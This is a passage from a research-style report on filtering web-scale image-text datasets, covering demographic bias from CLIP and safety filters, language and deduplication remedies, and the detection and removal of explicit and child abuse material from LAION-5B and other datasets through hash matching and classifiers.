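| Portraits of | Smaller model, LAION-400M | Smaller model, LAION-2B | Larger model, LAION-400M | Larger model, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
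| Asian men | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

When trained on the larger dataset rather than the smaller one, the smaller model (ViT-B/16) classified far fewer men as criminals, while the larger model (ViT-L/14) classified far more. Birhane and colleagues conclude that larger datasets make racist stereotypes worse in large models.

For Black and Latino men, however, the increase was almost entirely offset by a fall in "suspicious person", so one insulting label mostly replaced another. In the larger model, "suspicious person" fell by 65 points for Black men and 75 for Latino men, while "human being" rose slightly. Women fared worse on "human being", which fell by 56 points for white women and 41 for Latina women.

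The labels are also very sensitive to small changes. As in CLIP's training, each increase of 0.01 in a label's score multiplies its weight by about 2.7, so a slight shift in the vector for "criminal" can change the label of hundreds of portraits. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that choosing other labels or another model could reverse the results, and that batch size and the number of training passes probably affected them too. But in all the models they tested, Black and Latino people were still more likely to be labeled criminals than white and Asian people.

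None of this isolates the effect of the CLIP filter. Between the two datasets, LAION lowered its threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 but also covered much more of the web. Separating the effects of these changes would require a third dataset, as large as LAION-2B but filtered at the old threshold, and an unfiltered one for comparison.

### Changing the mix of languages

The easiest remedy Pouget and colleagues tested was changing the order of the data. They trained a model on translated global data for the first five sixths of the run and on English pairs for the rest. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet, at 70.3%, and beat it by two points on landmarks, at 45.9%. The reverse order worked less well, because those models gained on landmarks but lost more on ImageNet than the alternatives did.

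Mixing the two throughout training gave a better balance. A model trained on five English examples for every global one reached 70.3% on ImageNet and 46.4% on landmarks, while one trained on equal parts reached 69.7% and 48.3%. But mixing requires a new training run, whereas a developer who already has a global model can adapt it to English with about a twelfth of the computation.

Wang and colleagues instead repeated data in rare languages more often. They raised the combined share of seven such languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, from 0.8% to 7% of the training data. In a ViT-L trained on the full 100 billion pairs, average accuracy at matching pictures and captions in those languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in the other languages and by 0.7 points on the standard benchmarks.

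Repeating examples can't add pictures that are missing from the crawl. Māori accounts for 0.001% of the pages, so each Māori example appeared about a thousand times as often as before, yet the model matched a Māori caption to the right picture less than 4% of the time. The cultural average improved by 0.7 points with the full collection but fell slightly with the smaller samples, which contain less variety to repeat.

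*Meta CLIP 2* (2025) extends this idea to selecting data worldwide. Wang and colleagues report that their own results on balancing languages agree with it.

### Starting from native pages

Translating English captions into another language doesn't change which countries the pictures come from. *WAON* further trained SigLIP2, a multilingual model, on three Japanese datasets: its own 155 million image-caption pairs from Japanese web pages, the Japanese part of Re-LAION, and 1.45 billion English Re-LAION pairs with captions translated into Japanese. It then tested the model on 374 Japanese subjects, such as Shiba Inu dogs and Tokyo Tower.

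The original model got 87.8% right. Further training on the team's data raised this to 95.1%, and the Japanese part of Re-LAION raised it to 93.0%, but the much larger translated set lowered it to 76.8%. But on ImageNet with Japanese labels, the model trained on the translated set scored highest, at 51.7%, compared with 49.6% for the team's data and 47.4% for the Japanese part of Re-LAION.

These datasets differ in size and in the filter that produced them. For a fairer comparison, the team filtered all three with the same model, took 10 million pairs from each and trained for the same time. With SigLIP2 as the starting point, the two native datasets scored 91.6% and 90.6%, and the translated one scored 85.7%. The gap was much wider with an old OpenAI CLIP as the starting point, at 70.2% and 65.2% against 40.1%. Once the filter was the same, the two native datasets were nearly level in the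 SigLIP2 runs, which suggests that LAION's older multilingual filter may have caused part of the original difference.

This doesn't contradict the benefits of translation in *No Filter*. *No Filter* translated captions from all over the world into English and kept the original pictures, while the Japanese experiment translated captions that mostly came from Western pages. In the samples of 10 million, the typical Japanese subject appeared in 608 captions from the team's data but only 67 translated ones. The origin of the pages matters, so translation is harmless when it brings in new pages but harmful when it is used in place of them. The evidence covers only one country, though, and the test pictures came from Google Image Search, so they may favour well-known views.

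### Removing duplicates more fairly

Developers also shrink datasets by removing pictures that show nearly the same thing. The usual method, SemDeDup, groups similar images by their CLIP vectors, finds near-duplicates within each group and keeps the one farthest from the group's centre. *FairDeDup*, by Slyman, Lee and colleagues, changes only the last step. It uses written descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, and keeps whichever near-duplicate best matches the description least represented so far. In a group of doctors, this might mean keeping a picture of an older woman over a very similar one of a young man.

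Both methods removed half of LAION-400M while barely lowering scores on standard tests. Models trained on all the data had the right ImageNet label among their top five guesses 89.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% for models trained on either half. To measure fairness, the team had the models identify people's occupations in photographs and compared how often they were right for different groups. In the occupation with the largest gender gap, the difference was 30 percentage points with all the data, 35 after ordinary deduplication and 30 after the fairer version.

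However, the average gap between young and middle-aged people grew from 6.3 points with all the data to 7.5 with FairDeDup, while ordinary deduplication reduced it to 5.9. FairDeDup also relies on CLIP to judge who is in a picture, so it inherits CLIP's errors about people. Since it only chooses between near-duplicates, it can't restore anything that LAION's CLIP filter already removed.

### Reweighting after a safety filter

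OpenAI ran into a similar problem with DALL·E 2, its image generator from 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual images and set them to catch as many as possible. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless. An earlier OpenAI generator trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while a version trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

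The cause showed up in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may also have been biased, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats this explanation. If the captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, they would have had about 91 mentions of women for every 100 of men afterwards. That shift seems too small to make female chief executives nearly disappear. The filter may have affected pictures of women at work more than pictures of women in general, or OpenAI may have picked an extreme example. The company gives no counts of the generated images.

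To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave the remaining images different weights. It trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the image counts four times as much in training. Like the scores of quality classifiers, this weight is a ratio of how common something is in two collections, here the unfiltered and filtered data. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a powerful one would learn to recognise exactly what the filter removes and would give every surviving image about the same weight. The weak classifier detects only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and gives the surviving images in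 those categories more weight.

After reweighting, each word's frequency was within 1% of its frequency in the unfiltered data, with one slightly higher and the other slightly lower. OpenAI's post is inconsistent about which word became rarer, but either way the ratio of women to men was within about 2% of its original value. When OpenAI trained its filtered model further with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown the problem.

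The weights can only restore the proportions of the raw data, in which most of the chief executives were already men. They also can't replace the variety that the filter removed. If a filter removes three quarters of the pictures of a festival, giving the rest four times the weight restores the festival's share of training, but the model still learns from a quarter as many pictures.

The same correction would be harder to apply to a CLIP filter. Such a filter is supposed to change the data, for example by reducing the share of product pictures with useless captions. Weights that restored the original proportions would partly undo this. A developer would have to decide which changes to reverse, such as those in gender or country, and measure them. Those measurements would be subject to the same labelling errors as the audits.

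## How explicit and illegal material gets past the filters

The raw web contains legal pornography, intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess or distribute in most countries. Since CLIP scores measure only how well a caption fits its image, developers use an NSFW classifier to find these images by estimating how likely each one is sexually explicit. Some also compare each image with lists of known illegal files. LAION used only classifiers and keywords when it built LAION-5B.

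### A classifier built on CLIP vectors

LAION's NSFW classifier is a small neural network that scores pictures from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Its input is a vector that CLIP computes from the picture, rather than the picture itself. LAION had already computed these vectors for its search index, so scoring billions of images added little work. But the network can use only the information in those vectors. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which doesn't require a vector to record, for instance, exactly how old someone looks.

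Schuhmann and colleagues gathered about 682,000 images to train a classifier, mostly by searching LAION-400M for pictures whose CLIP vectors lay close to certain keywords. Most of the labels therefore came from CLIP's search results. The team counted about 40% of the images as unsafe, including suggestive photographs and pornographic drawings. If CLIP places an explicit picture far from the keywords, the search probably missed similar pictures, and a classifier that uses the same vectors may well miss it too.

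Gadre and colleagues retrained the classifier on the same images for use on CommonPool. Their version correctly classified 97.4% of held-out test images, compared with 96.1% for LAION's original. They also ran Google's SafeSearch, a commercial detector, on a sample of their data, but only to check the classifier and choose a threshold.

### What 97.4% accuracy leaves in

Suppose that 1% of 12.8 billion pairs are explicit, and that the classifier judges 97.4% of explicit images and 97.4% of harmless ones correctly.

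| | Explicit | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 128 million | 12.67 billion |
| Removed | 124.7 million | 329 million |
| Left in | 3.3 million | 12.34 billion |

The filtered dataset would still contain 3.3 million explicit images, and only 27% of the removed images would be explicit. If 3% of the original images were explicit, the share LAION's classifier found in LAION-5B, about 10 million explicit images would remain.

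This example assumes that the error rates for explicit and harmless images are equal, which a single accuracy figure can't confirm. Schuhmann and colleagues reported the two rates separately for an earlier classifier trained on the same images. It caught 96.45% of explicit images but also flagged 7.96% of harmless ones. At that rate, the pool in the example would lose about a billion harmless pairs.

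Gadre and colleagues accepted heavy losses of this kind by setting the threshold at 0.1, so the classifier removed any image with even a slightly suspicious score. In a random sample of 40,000 images, it flagged 14.4%, while SafeSearch flagged 3.5%. SafeSearch therefore did not flag at least three quarters of the images that the classifier flagged.

Their manual review appears to have found only two explicit images that SafeSearch had flagged and the classifier had missed. A rate of two in 40,000 would mean about 840,000 such images in the 16.8 billion pairs they downloaded. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100,000 to 3 million, not counting images that both detectors missed.

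### Explicit material in CommonPool

*Who's in and who's out?* gives a much higher estimate based on where the images came from. It used the internet company Cloudflare's categories to identify adult websites, and estimated that about 130 million pairs from such sites, or 1% of the pool, had passed the safety filters into CommonPool. About 33 million of them also passed the CLIP filter. Their pass rate was 25%, compared with 30% for the whole pool, so CLIP filtering barely changes the share of pairs from adult sites.

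Not all of the 130 million pairs contain explicit pictures, because adult sites also host logos, advertisements and portraits. The team did not examine the images, but they found sexually explicit captions that the filters had missed.

Gadre and colleagues tried to remove explicit captions from DataComp with Detoxify, a language model that scores text in seven categories, including threats, insults and sexual content. They discarded an image-caption pair if any score exceeded 0.1. They noticed that some explicit captions still got through, and that the model performed poorly on innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English. A threshold of 0.01 would have caught more, but in a test on a million captions it flagged 35% as insults and 33% as obscene.

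LAION's score also misses harmful captions because it depends only on the picture. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) applied the suggested threshold of 0.5 to a sample of LAION-2B-en and still found hateful and aggressive captions among the pairs rated safe. A classifier cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

### Faces and personal data

An ordinary family photograph can expose someone's private life without being explicit, so an NSFW classifier won't flag it. DataComp's download software blurs faces, which offers some protection, but the dataset's links still lead to the original pictures.

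Gadre and colleagues tested their face detector on 3,293 random images. It found every clearly visible face in 90.5% of the images that had any. Together with the detector's precision and accuracy, this implies that about 16% of the images contained faces and that the detector missed at least one face in about 1.5% of all images. In a pool of 12.8 billion images, that rate would leave roughly 190 million with an unblurred face.

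LAION-5B had no such blurring. In 2024 Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed this for only some of them, but removed every link that matched the list.

### LAION's early filters and the first warnings

Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, describes how LAION first tried to exclude illegal images. CLIP compared each picture with a list of category words, such as "selfie", "landscape" and several sexual terms. LAION tagged the picture "NSFW" if the two closest words were both sexual, "UNSURE" if one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. It dropped pictures tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if their captions contained words related to children or teenagers. It then used CLIP to look for children or teenagers in the images themselves. Other explicit pictures stayed in the dataset with their tags.

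Images tagged "UNLIKELY" skipped the caption check, so an error in the first step could let an illegal image through. LAION's hand check of 3,456 samples suggests such errors were common.

| | Explicit | Not explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged as explicit | 4 | 73 |
| Not tagged as explicit | 8 | 3,371 |

In a sample of 3,456 images, the tags were right 97.7% of the time but caught only 4 of the 12 explicit images. A filter that tagged nothing would have been right 99.7% of the time. Twelve images are too few for a precise estimate, but at the same rate of misses, LAION-400M would contain almost a million untagged explicit images. Schuhmann considered the explicit share, under 1%, low enough not to matter.

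Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, disagreed within weeks of the release. They entered ordinary words for women, relatives and nationalities into LAION's search page and got pornographic results, including scenes of sexual violence. They also looked for image-caption pairs whose caption contained "Desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, and whose caption or web address contained one of seven mostly sexual terms. They found 11,782 such pairs, and LAION had tagged 79% of them as unlikely to be explicit.

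That percentage may be too high. One of the seven terms was "hot", which also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel", so the search may have counted many harmless pairs. The researchers were mainly concerned about scale, and gave a hypothetical example in which 0.1% of a billion images showed child abuse, which would amount to a million images. The rates found later were far lower. The researchers opposed withdrawing the dataset, since that would also stop outsiders from examining it, and recommended a more restrictive licence.

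LAION released the larger LAION-5B the following March. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that LAION's lead engineer acknowledged in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filters had removed all illegal links. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, a website that hosted the dataset. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed it because of its caption. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had discussed some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

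### How hash matching works

Hash matching compares a file's fingerprint, or hash, with those of files that child protection organisations have already identified as illegal, so it doesn't need to interpret what the picture shows.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identifies an exact file. Saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality changes its hash completely, even though the picture looks the same. False matches are extremely rare, but a filter that compares these hashes misses resized or cropped copies.

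A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture changes a little. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid and compares 64 pairs of neighbouring cells, using one bit per pair to record which cell is brighter. Saving the bicycle photograph again might change 2 of the 64 bits. The software reports a match if two hashes differ in no more than a set number of bits. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which investigators use to find known abuse images, works on the same principle with a more elaborate hash.

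A looser limit on differing bits catches more altered copies but also produces far more false matches. If the bits of unrelated pictures agree only by chance, a limit of 10 differing bits falsely matches about one picture in 100 million to a given hash on the list, or 10 in a billion. A limit of 16 falsely matches about one in 26,000, or 39,000 in a billion. Real pictures share patterns such as bright skies, so their bits aren't independent and the actual rates will differ.

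Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported. A learned classifier can, but it makes many more mistakes.

### Thiel's search of LAION-5B

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating in September 2023 after someone outside the organisation told his team about suspicious entries. PhotoDNA found no matches in that first sample. Thiel then searched the dataset using hash matching, learned classifiers and the vectors that LAION had published (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

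He described the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with the links that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched and hashed each picture so the researchers never had to download or view it. They passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to examine such material and could rule out false matches.

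The team then used the confirmed images' CLIP vectors to find similar images elsewhere in the dataset, and sent the hundreds of thousands of candidates to PhotoDNA as well. They used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to look for abuse images not yet on any list, and the Canadian centre checked its strongest results. Finally, the team compared the exact hashes in LAION's metadata with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States.

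404 Media reports that the search found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Some came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

Thiel's report calls this a "significant undercount". About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, although developers who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have had the pictures. He also chose not to check every link. He recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion would have taken 37 years. He started with the images that LAION's classifier had given high scores, so his search was most thorough where the classifier had already worked. Abuse images with low scores were less likely to be found, though they could still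 turn up as neighbours of known ones or as exact matches.

Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times what he had found. That would mean about 2,000 to 5,000 images if he meant the confirmed ones, or 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant all the suspected ones.

### Tagged but not removed

According to Thiel, LAION's classifier had flagged most of the abuse images in the explicit category, giving them scores above 0.9. The images remained in the dataset because LAION had chosen to tag explicit images instead of deleting them. Schuhmann and colleagues said they did this to encourage research on cleaning datasets and to let users decide what to include. They also warned that the tags weren't reliable enough to create a completely safe subset.

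Thiel began his search with high-scoring images, so his figure can't measure how well the classifier worked. LAION's later check is better evidence because it compared the whole dataset, regardless of score, with lists of known hashes. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of all matches scored above 0.99. But it doesn't break the scores down by list, and the total includes the images Thiel found.

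Deleting every image the classifier scored above 0.95 would have removed most of the known abuse images while discarding less than 3% of the dataset. But the classifier could not have distinguished those images from legal pornography. Even at a threshold of 0.45, it flags about 79,000 images for every known link to suspected abuse material.

Thiel also criticises the developers who trained early image generators on pictures that LAION had tagged as explicit. They could have used the tags to exclude those pictures, though this might not stop a model from producing explicit images.

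LAION could have filtered better from the start by working with a child safety organisation during the crawl. Thiel argues that this could have removed all known abuse images, which is too strong because altered copies can escape hash matching. He is right that LAION's keywords were a poor substitute. One of them was "underaged", a legal term that people who share such material are unlikely to use and that CLIP probably hasn't learned.

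### The withdrawal

On 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking its datasets offline. It said it had a "zero tolerance policy" for illegal content and was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and reports abuse material.

LAION later complained that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg journalists only a day before the report came out. Researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the organisation responsible first, so that it can fix the flaw before it becomes public. Gizmodo reports that LAION withdrew the data after receiving an advance copy of the report, which fits LAION's account if that copy came from the press.

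The complaint about late notice has some merit. LAION took the dataset down as soon as it heard about the material, so an earlier warning could have stopped downloads weeks sooner. But late notice doesn't explain how the material got into the dataset, or why LAION had not checked its links against hash lists after the public warnings of 2021.

Correcting the dataset was harder than withdrawing it. If LAION had published a version without the illegal links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two and obtained a list of abuse images. To prevent this, LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time.

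### Re-LAION-5B

LAION obtained hash lists from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel. It compared them with hashes of LAION-5B's images that researchers had computed in early 2023 for a study of data tampering. This let LAION find matches without opening any of the links.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
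| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total reported by LAION | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, more than the 2,236 links that matched, so the lists must overlap. LAION removed all 2,236, about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset. It then used the old NSFW scores to remove more, and released two versions of the result.

| Version | Additional rule | Share of LAION-5B removed |
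|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Drop if the score is above 0.95 and the caption contains a suspicious keyword | 1.1% (65 million) |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Also drop if the score is above 0.45 | 3.0% (176 million) |

LAION says it chose 0.95 because no match scored lower, though its own record of the work mentions 92 of Thiel's samples that did. LAION could remove those 92 by their hashes, but they show that the research version's rule would miss some similar images that are not on any list. That rule also depends on the caption, so it could miss an abuse image with an innocuous one. The stricter version removes most explicit images regardless of their captions.

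The hashes also help with future downloads. A website can replace the picture behind a link, and a developer who compares the new file's hash with LAION's will notice the change.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to suspected abuse material that its partners knew of in July 2024. It argues that many of those links are probably dead, and that the figure refutes claims of many thousands of links.

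The number of working links may well be lower than 2,236, but the number of abuse images in the original dataset could be higher, because LAION's check could find only exact copies of files on its lists. It would miss resized copies of known images and any image nobody had reported. Many of the links would still have worked in 2022, so dead links matter less for models trained then.

LAION's own counts show how much exact matching misses. The two organisations' lists, with more than 16 million hashes, matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089 links matched only the 3,114 hashes from Thiel's targeted search, which nearly doubled the total. His search missed 522 links that matched the organisations' lists.

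The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many images both searches missed. If the organisations' lists had no matches in common, the organisations found 625 of Thiel's 1,714 links, or 36%. If they also found 36% of all the abuse images in the dataset, the total would be about 3,100. That figure is more likely to be too low, because the calculation assumes the searches were independent, but both relied on the Canadian centre's records and would tend to miss the same images. However, some of Thiel's hashes may belong to suspected images that nobody confirmed, which could make the estimate too high.

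The evidence therefore supports a total in the low thousands for material these searches could detect. It doesn't establish that there were many thousands, but LAION's check can't rule that out.

### Abuse material in a nudity dataset

Developers need explicit images to train a classifier that detects them, and these training sets can also contain illegal material. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from sources including social media and adult websites. Researchers use it to build nudity detectors. The centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse or exploitation material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims who had already been identified.

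That is about one image in 1,000, roughly 2,500 times the rate of known links in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the centre also reviewed images by hand and counted a broader range of material. A higher rate is unsurprising in a collection built to include nudity. This figure is also a minimum, because the centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it.

The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 projects, 13 used the images and 29 used the classifier. Researchers in the second group may never have possessed the images their safety tool was trained on.

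LAION's classifier could have the same problem. Schuhmann and colleagues took most of their explicit training images from LAION-400M, about two years before LAION withdrew that dataset for a safety check. Gadre and colleagues then reused the images. Developers could reduce this risk by running hash matching on a classifier's training set before using the classifier to filter other data.

### Amazon's million reports

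Amazon's automated scans of public web data collected for its AI models flagged 1,098,047 items as suspected abuse images in 2025, according to its April letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee (Amazon, 2026). Amazon removed all of them before training and reported them to NCMEC. Its staff later reviewed the reports, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671, which puts the scans' precision at 0.4%, or about one confirmed report in 250.

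These errors came from comparing files with hashes of known abuse images, not from an NSFW classifier, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She cites an Amazon spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. As in the 64-bit example, a loose limit on how much hashes can differ can produce huge numbers of false matches when a company scans a large part of the web.

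Amazon's letter supersedes the press reports of January 2026, in which Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) described hundreds of thousands of pieces of content that Amazon believed included abuse. Newspapers had earlier misread reports labeled "Generative AI" as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that label in the first half of 2025, and it had used the label because the files came from AI training data. Amazon says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. If precision in those months was the same as in the whole year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 concerned real abuse images.

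The false matches did little harm to the training data, since losing a million images hardly matters in a corpus of billions. A loose threshold therefore makes sense for removing images, but much less sense for reporting them to an organisation that has to find victims. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, which left it little to investigate. Amazon could have removed everything its scan flagged but reported only what its staff had confirmed. It has since added filters that it says greatly reduce false positives, and it has given NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed images where it had them.

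Amazon doesn't disclose how many files it scanned or how many abuse images the scan missed. Readers therefore can't use the 4,376 confirmed cases to work out how common such material is on the web or the loose threshold's recall.

### Using several detectors together

LAION and the Stanford Internet Observatory both recommend that developers check new datasets against hash lists from child protection organisations. Classifiers are still necessary for legal pornography and for abuse images that nobody has reported. The image dataset MONET uses both approaches, though its hash matching is indirect.

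Aubin and colleagues checked the LAION-2B-en images against the stricter version of Re-LAION and removed 1.29 million of them. They then applied three NSFW detectors, two open-source and one their own, which left 118.6 million images.

Removing every image that any detector flags works best when the detectors make different mistakes. If three detectors each miss 10% of explicit images and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of explicit images get past all three. If they learned from similar data, they will often miss the same images and the gain will be smaller. False positives also accumulate. Three independent detectors that each flag 5% of harmless images would together remove 14% of them.

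In MONET, the three detectors removed only about 1% of the remaining images, so they can't have wrongly removed much more than that. It is harder to determine how many explicit images remain, and Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can guarantee complete coverage. The Re-LAION check lets them benefit from hash lists they don't have access to, but only for images that came from LAION. They still depend on a classifier to detect resized copies of known abuse images and abuse images that nobody had reported by July 2024.

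## Removal or suppression in image generators

An image generator can draw things that appear in none of its training pictures. Models described in *GLIDE* (2021), an OpenAI paper, could draw a hedgehog using a calculator because they could combine what they had learned about hedgehogs and calculators separately. Much of a generator's usefulness comes from this ability, but it also means that a developer can delete every picture of a forbidden subject and still end up with a model that can draw it.

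Child abuse images are the most serious case. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* describes two ways a general-purpose model can gain the ability to produce them. It may learn from abuse images in its training data, like those found in LAION-5B, or it may combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Hash matching helps only with the first, so Thorn advises developers not to train a model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children. It gives the same advice for video and audio.

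Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed in 2024 to child-safety principles from Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promises to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in training data. It is hard to tell how far the others have gone. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a report on the first year, says that companies filtered several datasets for abuse material but that more companies need a plan for the risk of models combining depictions of children with adult sexual content. The companies supplied the report's figures, and Thorn did not verify them.

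Developers can avoid training an image generator on both children and sexual content by removing either one from the training data. *Who's in and who's out?* discusses the more drastic option of removing all people. That would also prevent some other misuse, such as fake pictures of politicians, but automated detectors would miss some people.

### Filtering out children

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes images of children from an image generator's training data. They chose to filter out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

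They define a concept as a property together with a function that returns "true" for every image showing something with that property. For "child", the property is being a person under 18, and drawings and images showing only part of a body also count. Filtering the concept means removing every image-caption pair for which the function returns "true". Nobody has such a function for billions of images, so developers use a detector that approximates it. A filter can therefore fail because the developer chose the wrong concept to remove or the detector misses examples of the right one.

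The team compared more than 20 detectors on labelled samples from CC3M, a set of web pictures with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software detected a face. The table shows the detectors with the highest recall for each kind of input. LLaVA-7B is an open model that answers questions about pictures, and DeepSeek-V3 is a language model.

| Dataset | Input | Detector | Child images caught | Other images flagged |
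|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA-7B and a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The word list raised recall but caused many false alarms, because it matched strings inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". On CC3M, the combined detector removed 27.2% of images, although only about 7% of the dataset shows children. Roughly three quarters of the images it removed therefore had no child in them.

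A detector with 94% recall for images of children still misses many of them in a large dataset. CC3M has 2.27 million images. An estimated 41.9% show people, and 16.9% of those show a child, which makes about 161,000 images of children. The detector misses 6.1% of these, or about 9,800. If children were as common in LAION-2B-en, which has 2.32 billion image-text pairs, the same detector would miss about 10 million.

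The detector with the highest recall was too slow and expensive to run on all 34.3 million images in LAION-Face, so Creţu and colleagues used the LLaVA detector, which took nine days on eight graphics processors and caught 87.3% of child images in the sample. They estimate that about 519,000 child images remained. The sample contained only 237 child images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 350,000 to 690,000.

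The team then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the generators with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, with the glasses replacing the sexual content. They concluded that current child filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through a provider, and none to open-weight models.

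The stand-in makes the experiment possible, but it can't show exactly how much protection a filter gives against real abuse images. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), Creţu says researchers need better stand-ins. She also says many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work.

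### Mothers and playgrounds

A filter that removes images of children also removes whatever else those images show. Creţu and colleagues found little change in a standard measure of overall image quality, but this average can obscure changes in particular subjects. They therefore had each model generate 50 images of a playground, 50 of a woman and 50 of a mother.

The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model was not. The team's explanation is that every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and faces in playgrounds are usually children's. More than half the images in CC3M show no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably passed the filter.

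The filtered models drew women at least as reliably as before, and some drew mothers more reliably. But the mothers looked older, and the filtered LAION-Face model drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other artistic styles. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models had often shown mothers with babies. Women photographed with babies tend to be young, so removing images of babies probably removed many of the younger mothers too.

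A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems and created others. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked older and women no longer looked more like paintings, but with CC3M, there were fewer recognisable playgrounds and more artistic depictions of mothers. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only 50 images per subject and many comparisons.

A larger dataset would probably retain enough playgrounds for a model to learn from, but it would not necessarily correct the age of the mothers. The filter would still remove young mothers at a higher rate than older ones. OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 similarly made women rarer in the data when it removed sexual images.

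### Two earlier attempts

In 2021, OpenAI trained the public version of GLIDE on a dataset of several hundred million images from which it had removed pictures of people, along with some violent pictures and hate symbols. Testers could not get the model to draw recognisable humans.

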